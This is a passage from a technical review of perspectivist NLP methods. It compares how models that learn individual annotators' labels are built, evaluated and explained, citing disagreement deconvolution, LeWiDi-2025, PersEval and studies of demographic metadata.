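*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) estimates how much such a summary leaves out. The researchers trained models on 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators had labelled for moral values such as care and fairness. For each annotator, one version added a fixed amount to the score of each answer, which captures only a general tendency. Another gave every annotator a full output layer, much as in the multi-task model. On individual labels, the average F1 score was 62.6 with no information about the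 annotator, 66.8 with the fixed amounts and 72.8 with the full layers. General tendencies accounted for about four of the ten points gained, and most of the rest presumably came from how each person reacted to particular content. Some of the gain may have another source, since different sets of annotators labelled different groups of tweets.

### Overlap between the categories

In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the fixed amounts are a bias and the full layers are closer to an individual perspective, but they differ only in how much the model can learn about each person. The survey's categories separate such methods too sharply.

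Beliefs and bias are especially hard to tell apart. The survey's category for beliefs includes work by Jan Kocoń and colleagues, who borrow an idea from recommender systems and represent each person as a list of numbers learned from that person's labels. They also measure a person's bias as the distance between that person's labels and the average of other people's, which is nearly the definition of PEB. The title of a paper by Kocoń, Gruza and colleagues, *Learning Personal Human Biases and Representations for Subjective Tasks*, mentions both biases and representations.

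The three papers on individual perspectives also use people's earlier labels. Kanclerz and colleagues used them in 2021 for offensive and aggressive texts, and in 2022 compared three personalised methods on three datasets. Ngo and colleagues (2022) extended Kocoń's models to predict emotions. Kanclerz and colleagues (2021) and Ngo and colleagues both found personal information most useful for controversial material. This is to be expected, because a general model already predicts people's labels well where they agree.

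Kocoń is an author on most of the papers in these three categories, so they are better read as one research programme than as three independent lines of evidence. A different problem with the disagreement category is that it combines a method for groups with one for individuals. Elsewhere in the survey, Frenda and colleagues mention the multi-task model together with PEB as work that preserves individual views.

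Xu and Jurgens instead sort models by prediction target and pooling. The target can be a consensus label, each annotator's label, each group's label or the whole distribution of labels. Pooling is how much of what the model learns is shared across annotators. A model trained on majority labels pools annotators completely, the ensemble of 18 models does not pool them at all, and the multi-task model pools them partially through its shared encoder. This scheme explains the Gab results better than the survey's categories do, since the ensemble and the multi-task model had the same target but differed in pooling. Most of the work on perspectives, beliefs and bias would fall under individual labels with partial pooling, but so would much other work, and the scheme does not distinguish finely within that large class.

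Xu and Jurgens also distinguish models with one output layer per annotator from models with annotator embeddings. An embedding is a short list of numbers that the model learns for each person. The prediction for text *i* and annotator *j* is

*p*(*y*ᵢⱼ | *h*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) = softmax(*φ*(*h*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)).

Here *h*ᵢ is the encoded text, *e*ⱼ is the annotator's embedding, and *φ* is a function, shared by all annotators, that combines the two. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

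Because the function is shared, embeddings cope better with many annotators who each label little. A multi-task model built on BERT would need a separate layer for each of the 17,280 participants in ToxCR, with 1,538 adjustable numbers for a yes/no answer, learned from perhaps 20 labels. With embeddings, the model learns from everyone's labels how types of people react to types of text, and each person's own labels only have to determine a few dozen numbers. Someone whose 20 answers resemble those of a more active annotator receives a similar embedding and similar predictions. Embeddings help less with someone who resembles nobody else, because other people's labels are less useful for predicting theirs.

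### How well the models predict dissenters

A perspectivist model should accurately predict the labels of people whom a majority vote overrules. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, using 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of yes/no labels or ratings. The algorithms included the multi-task design with five different text encoders, methods from recommender systems, a new model for tabular data and simple averages. They excluded large language models because these cost too much and had done no better in preliminary trials.

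For each annotator, they calculated a disagreement score, which is the average share of other annotators who gave the same text a different answer. They also calculated sparsity, the share of texts that the annotator had not labelled. They then fitted a regression of the form

error = *α* + *β*_D × disagreement + *β*_S × sparsity + *γ* × test labels + residual.

Error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating scale's range. The constant *α* has a separate value for each combination of algorithm and dataset, so the regression compares annotators only within the same dataset and under the same algorithm. The regression includes a logarithm of the number of test labels because annotators with few labels were less likely to appear in the test data. All three predictors are measured in standard deviations.

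The coefficient for disagreement was 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.033. On a 100-point scale, each additional standard deviation of disagreement adds 250 to the mean squared error. If a model typically missed one person's ratings by 30 points, it would miss those of a comparable person who disagreed one standard deviation more by about 34. The effect remained when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out any one family of algorithms. The coefficient for sparsity was 0.001 and not significantly different from zero.

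The disagreement score does not distinguish dissent from carelessness. In the invented example, D and B both score 0.5, D because of the coded jokes and B partly because of the slip. No model can predict random slips, so some of the extra error may come from careless annotators rather than from neglect of unusual views. The study shows that current methods are less accurate for annotators who disagree with the others, but not how much of the extra error a better method could correct.

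The result on sparsity also has limits. The estimate weighted each annotator by their number of test labels, and the test data held only 5% of all labels, so people who had labelled very little barely influenced it. Averaging over 15 algorithms could also hide a penalty in one design, such as the weak output layers that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found on GoEmotions. Finally, the study compared different people rather than removing labels from the same person to see whether predictions became worse.

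Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement, though they concede that they did not test this. For a perspectivist, such guidelines could defeat the purpose, because a model may score better only because the guidelines have removed the views it was supposed to learn. Repeated labelling would be more useful, because researchers could measure the models' errors on the answers that people give consistently.

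## Testing and explaining the models

Frenda and colleagues found less work on testing and explaining perspectivist models than on any other step, and their survey describes just one method for each. They suggest that perspectivist testing is hard because it needs new benchmarks and measures, and that both steps depend on datasets and models that were still immature. Basile and coauthors had already argued in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) that researchers who collect and model several labels per text should also consider those labels when testing their models.

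### Disagreement deconvolution

The survey's example of testing is *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Classifiers for toxic comments scored almost perfectly in tests, yet people often objected to their decisions. The tests compared each decision with a majority label, whereas Gordon and colleagues wanted to know what share of people would agree with it.

People make slips, so counting individual labels does not quite answer this. The researchers therefore define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same text many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. The flip probability, *f*, is the chance that a label differs from the same annotator's primary label. The survey's summary could be misread as comparing each label with the most common answer among all annotators. In the invented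 example, D's "yes" on a coded joke differs from the majority answer but is not a flip, because D would give it again.

Repeated labels make it possible to estimate *f*. When someone answers the same yes/no question twice, the answers differ if exactly one of them is a flip. The rate of self-disagreement is therefore *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2. The method has four steps:

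1. Sort the texts into bands by how far annotators disagreed about them, measure *r* in each band and convert it to *f*.
2. Correct the share of each label. If *p* is the observed share of "toxic" and *p*\* is the share among primary labels, then *p* = (1 − *f*)*p*\* + *f*(1 − *p*\*), so *p*\* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*). Negative results become zero.
3. Draw about ten new labels for each text from the corrected shares.
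4. Score the model's single answer for each text against all of these labels.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, which includes 100,696 repeated labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *f* was 17.6%. For a comment with six "toxic" labels and four "not toxic" labels, they estimate that 54% of labels are primary and toxic, 28% are primary and not toxic, and 18% are not primary. Removing the non-primary labels raises the "toxic" share from 60% to about 65%.

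They then tested an "oracle", an imaginary model that always gives the majority answer, and a real model built on a popular design from a public competition. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic item above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Tested against | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | majority labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
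| Oracle | uncorrected individual labels | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Oracle | corrected individual labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Real model | majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real model | corrected individual labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The fall from 0.95 to 0.73 in the abstract compares the best published models with the oracle. For the one real model tested, the score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The oracle's recall may be the most informative figure, because it shows that a model that matches the majority on every comment still misses half of the "toxic" judgements that individual people would stand by. On tasks with less disagreement, scores stayed high after the correction. The oracle's accuracy was 99.7% for choosing the sense of a word and 91.1% for recognising objects in images, but only 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles.

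Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy if the classifier gives everyone the same answer, but not of every measure. The real model's recall was slightly higher than the oracle's, and a model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher ROC AUC, because the oracle only sorts comments into two classes. More importantly for perspectivists, the limit doesn't apply to a model that predicts a separate answer for each person.

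The correction is only partly successful. In 2,662 cases, an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could observe that person's usual answer. Compared with single uncorrected labels, the method brought the oracle's accuracy 27% closer to the value based on usual answers, and its ROC AUC 36% closer. One weakness is that it assigns the same *f* to everyone in a band. D and E never change their answers on the coded jokes, but with *f* at 17.6% the method would still cut their share from 40% to 35%. The method also estimates only shares, so the new test set cannot be used to test whether a model can predict who holds which view.

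### Scoring soft labels and individual labels separately

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements competition, which tested these two abilities separately. Systems predicted the soft label of each text in one task and each annotator's own label in the other. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and inference between sentences.

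In one item from the sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi". Four annotators rated the response's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows the scores for three possible predictions.

| Predicted ratings | Normalised error (individual labels) | Wasserstein distance (soft labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 3, 1, 2, 1 | 30% | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 85% | 4.25 |

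Predicting 1 for everyone gives individual errors of 0, 2, 0 and 1. Dividing each by 5, the range of the scale, and averaging gives 15%. The Wasserstein distance measures how much of the predicted distribution has to move, and how far, to match the real one. Here a quarter has to move one step, from 1 to 2, and another quarter two steps, from 1 to 3, which gives 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75. The prediction in the second row has exactly the right mix of ratings but assigns them to the wrong people, so it gets a perfect soft score and twice the individual error of the first prediction.

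The earlier editions measured soft labels with cross-entropy, −Σ *t* log *p*, where *t* is the real share of an answer and *p* the predicted share. The organisers dropped it because Rizzi and coauthors had shown in 2024 that it has counterintuitive properties. Xu and Jurgens mention a lack of symmetry and unfair penalties. For example, if annotators split 60 to 40 and a model predicts exactly that, its cross-entropy is 0.67. If all annotators agree and the model gives their answer a probability of only 60%, its cross-entropy is 0.51. The second prediction is worse but gets the better score, since lower is better. In the sarcasm example, predicting 1 for everyone and predicting 6 for everyone both have infinite cross-entropy, because they give zero probability to ratings that someone chose.

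The competition used the Wasserstein distance for the two datasets with rating scales. For irony and inference, it used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and real shares. Both distances are zero for a perfect prediction, but the largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the scale, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

The ranking for individual labels includes nine teams and two baselines, one that guessed at random and one that always gave the most frequent label in the training data. The most-frequent-label baseline came fifth of the 11 entries, partly because three of the five teams below it had skipped at least one dataset and received the random baseline's score there. The results by dataset are therefore more informative.

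| Dataset | Annotators | Error of most-frequent-label baseline | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

On irony, only the winning system was significantly better than the baseline, predicting 71% of labels correctly compared with the baseline's 68%. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the task hard. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best systems clearly beat the baseline on sarcasm, where the data had more annotators and far fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with 186 for irony).

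The low errors on paraphrases and inference should also be interpreted with some caution. The three best systems took the annotators' written explanations of their labels as input. Leonardelli and colleagues do not say whether these included the explanations for the test items, which could largely reveal the labels.

The three best systems overall calculated their soft labels from their predictions for individuals. This is some evidence that modelling individuals also helps predict the distribution. But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how the systems would perform for a new annotator.

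### PersEval and new users

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with a framework for testing models on people who did not supply the main training labels. Basile and Bernardi co-wrote both this paper and the survey. The framework divides people into annotators, whose labels train the model, and users, on whom the researchers test it. Each test item pairs a text with a user.

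In the named setting, the model receives users' traits, such as gender, nationality or generation, while in the unnamed setting it receives only an identifier for each user. A model can't infer anything from the identifier of a person it has never seen, so the unnamed setting always includes adaptation, in which the model gets a few of the user's own labels. It can get them in the training data or after training, for instance in a prompt. Adaptation is optional in the named setting.

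PersEval also calculates F1 in several ways. The global score counts all labels together, so users who gave many labels dominate it. The user score averages the F1 scores of individual users, which gives everyone equal weight. The text score does the same for texts, and the trait score does it for groups such as nationalities, which can reveal that a model works worse for one group than for another. None of these scores separately measures performance for users who often disagree with others, for whom Lowmanstone and colleagues found larger errors.

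Lo and colleagues tried the framework on five datasets. The table gives global F1 scores for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, when the training data contained none of the test texts.

| Dataset | Text only | Traits | Traits and a few labels | Identifier and a few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (irony) | .555 | .542 | .550 | .534 |
| Brexit-HS (offensiveness) | .567 | .558 | .544 | .512 |
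| Measuring Hate Speech | .688 | .691 | .689 | .692 |
| MultiDomain-Agreement (offensiveness) | .665 | no traits recorded | no traits recorded | .665 |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | .340 | .400 | .420 | .434 |

Information about the user clearly helped only on DICES. On EPIC, adding traits lowered the global score from .555 to .542 and also lowered the user and text scores. The Brexit-HS results are weak evidence because the dataset has only six annotators, and dividing them into annotators and users leaves very few people in each group.

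The gain on DICES also depends on how the researchers divided the data. DICES has only 350 conversations, and all 123 annotators rated every one. When Lo and colleagues included the test conversations in the training data, with other people's labels, the score from text alone rose to .440. Adding traits raised it only to .453, and the best result with a few labels was .457. Information about the annotator therefore added little when the training data already included other people's labels for the same conversation.

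### Metadata or past labels?

Most of the evidence suggests that a person's traits are a poor substitute for their earlier labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether traits improve a model that already has the labels. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the average behaviour of a group. They used 111,780 labels by 5,002 annotators from ToxCR and started with the multi-task model of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues. They added a layer for each group, for example one for women and one for men, between the model's shared encoder and the annotators' output layers. As a control, they also assigned people to groups at random.

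Adding group layers for gender, age, education or sexual orientation produced no significant gain. For women, F1 was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with random groups. For men, it was 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. The traits may still be useful by themselves, because the baseline already learned from each person's labels and may have picked up the same information indirectly. Jury Learning had reported a benefit from group information on the same dataset, but compared its model with one that predicted aggregated labels.

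In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of information. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The model received either the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with an annotator identifier, or all of these together. The identifier lets the model connect a new text with the same person's labels in the training data.

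For annotators whom the model had seen in training, traits improved the predictions on all five tasks, but identifiers improved them much more. Adding traits to identifiers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither traits nor identifiers helped noticeably. Traits helped mainly with annotators who had a unique combination of them. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, this description works as an identifier, and the model learns her habits rather than anything about Hispanic women.

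This could also explain why two teams in the 2025 competition got different results from annotator metadata. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels produced large gains, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, twinhter, found metadata most useful on the datasets with few annotators. When a dataset has only four annotators, a few traits are probably enough to tell them apart.

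In PersEval, traits helped RoBERTa with new users on DICES, which seems to contradict the finding on new annotators. But Orlikowski and colleagues, who used a version of the same data for their safety task, tested new annotators on texts that could also appear in training. The comparable result in PersEval is therefore the small gain from .440 to .453. It remains unclear whether traits help when both the person and the text are new. Repeating the test on new people and new texts with shuffled traits, like the random groups in the 2023 study, would show whether the larger gain on DICES comes from the traits themselves.

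Lo and colleagues also prompted two language models without training them on the datasets. Their scores for Llama 3.1 8B do not support their claim that demographic information consistently helped. On EPIC, adding demographic traits to the text lowered F1 from .529 to .484, while adding five of the user's earlier labels raised it to .546. On Measuring Hate Speech, traits lowered F1 from .593 to .515, and five labels raised it to .626. On Brexit-HS, by contrast, traits raised F1 from .502 to .527, and earlier labels lowered it to .330.

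A developer who can ask each user to label a few texts should prefer this to asking about age or gender. The labels are usually more informative, and the developer avoids collecting sensitive data and guessing someone's opinion from their group. The gain may still be small, as the RoBERTa results show, and the competition's systems had far more labels to learn from, with dozens or hundreds for most annotators. The evidence against metadata is also mainly about standard demographic traits. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiang and coauthors in which attitudes directly related to the task were more useful than demographics.

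### Comparing what two classifiers react to

A good score doesn't show why a model predicts different answers for different people. The survey covers only one explanation method. *Change My Mind* (Mastromattei, Basile and Zanzotto, 2022) compares classifiers trained on labels from different groups, in this case the target and control groups of Brexit-HS.

The classifiers process a sentence as a syntax tree, which divides it into phrases, smaller phrases and finally words. A "heat" tree then marks how strongly each part influenced the prediction. The researchers can put the same sentence through both classifiers and compare the trees. In the invented example, one classifier would learn from A, B and C and the other from D and E. If the second classifier had learned the coded insult, its tree for a new joke would highlight the insulting phrase, while the first classifier's tree would not. According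 to the abstract of *Change My Mind*, the words that made a sentence offensive depended on the annotators' cultural background, and whole phrases mattered as well as single words.

Frenda and colleagues call the experiment a pilot, and three annotators per group are too few to support general claims about cultures. Two classifiers trained on small datasets may also differ by chance. Training a classifier twice on the same group's labels would show how much the trees vary by chance alone.

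Another problem is that a heat tree shows what influenced the classifier, which may not be what the annotators objected to. Mastromattei, Ranaldi and colleagues (2022) found in *Syntax and prejudice* that KERM-HATE, one of these syntax-based classifiers, outperformed classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa on standard datasets. But its heat trees for recent divisive topics showed that it still carried prejudice from its original training data.

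Xu and Jurgens describe the comparison of classifiers as a step towards explaining disagreement, but say it is limited to a single domain and largely qualitative. They point out that most explanation methods in NLP were designed for models that give one answer per text, so they give little insight into why annotators disagree or where a model stores the differences between them. Newer methods for models with several annotators can show which features influenced a prediction, but researchers have rarely checked these explanations against the annotators' behaviour.

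Behavior Alignment Explainability, proposed by Zhang and coauthors in 2025, is meant to provide such a check by testing whether explanations reproduce the real pattern of agreement between annotators. For example, the explanations for D and E should resemble each other more than they resemble those for A. Xu and Jurgens also want to trace a perspective through the whole model, from the words of a text to the prediction, and to separate real differences of view from noise. The paraphrase and inference data from the 2025 competition could help with part of this, because researchers could compare a model's explanation with the reasons the annotators wrote down.
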